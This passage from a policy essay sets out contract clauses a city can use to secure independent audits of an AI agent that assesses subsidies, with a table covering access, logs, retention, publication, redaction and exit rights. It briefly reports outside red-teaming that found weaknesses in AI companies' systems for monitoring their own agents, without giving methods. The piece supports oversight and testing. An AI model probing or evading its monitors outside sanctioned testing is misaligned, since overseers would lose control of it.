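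Outsiders can also make a company safer. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI after another three weeks' work. A company that refuses such testing stays unaware of the weaknesses it would have found. The subsidy agent's assessor can usually work on a test copy with invented claims, so a data theft would not expose any household's income.

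### Writing access into the contract

The city cannot rely on the law or the embedded assessors to get the subsidy agent examined, so it has to obtain access through its contract with the software firm. It should do so before signing, while the firm still wants the sale. The voluntary agreements show which points need settling. The periods below are only suggestions.

| Point | Clause for the subsidy agent |
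|---|---|
| Who may look | Any assessor that the council's audit committee appoints; the firm can object only to a direct competitor |
| What they see | Instructions, logs, tool calls, version history and a test copy, within ten working days of a request |
| Retention | The firm and the city keep records of each decision until the period for appeals has ended, and for at least two years |
| Publication | The firm gets 15 working days to correct factual errors and has no veto |
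| Redaction | Only personal data, security weaknesses and listed trade secrets; the report marks every gap, and the regulator or an agreed arbitrator can read the full text |
| Ending access | If the firm withdraws access, the city may stop using the agent and leave the contract without a penalty |

The last clause addresses the weakness that Gyges identified, but it works only if the city keeps enough caseworkers to do without the agent. Otherwise the firm knows that the city will probably stay.

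The software firm may not be able to pass on everything the model's developer holds, so it should list in the contract which records and tests it can't provide. A group of 40 cities could negotiate better terms than a single city could, such as advance notice of changes to the model and the right to keep testing the old version for three months.

Some firms will refuse most of these terms. The city can still send its own test claims and examine its own letters, payments and appeals, if the terms of use don't forbid testing or publishing the results. Such a ban is easy to miss among the standard conditions, and the city should have it removed even if the firm agrees to no other change.
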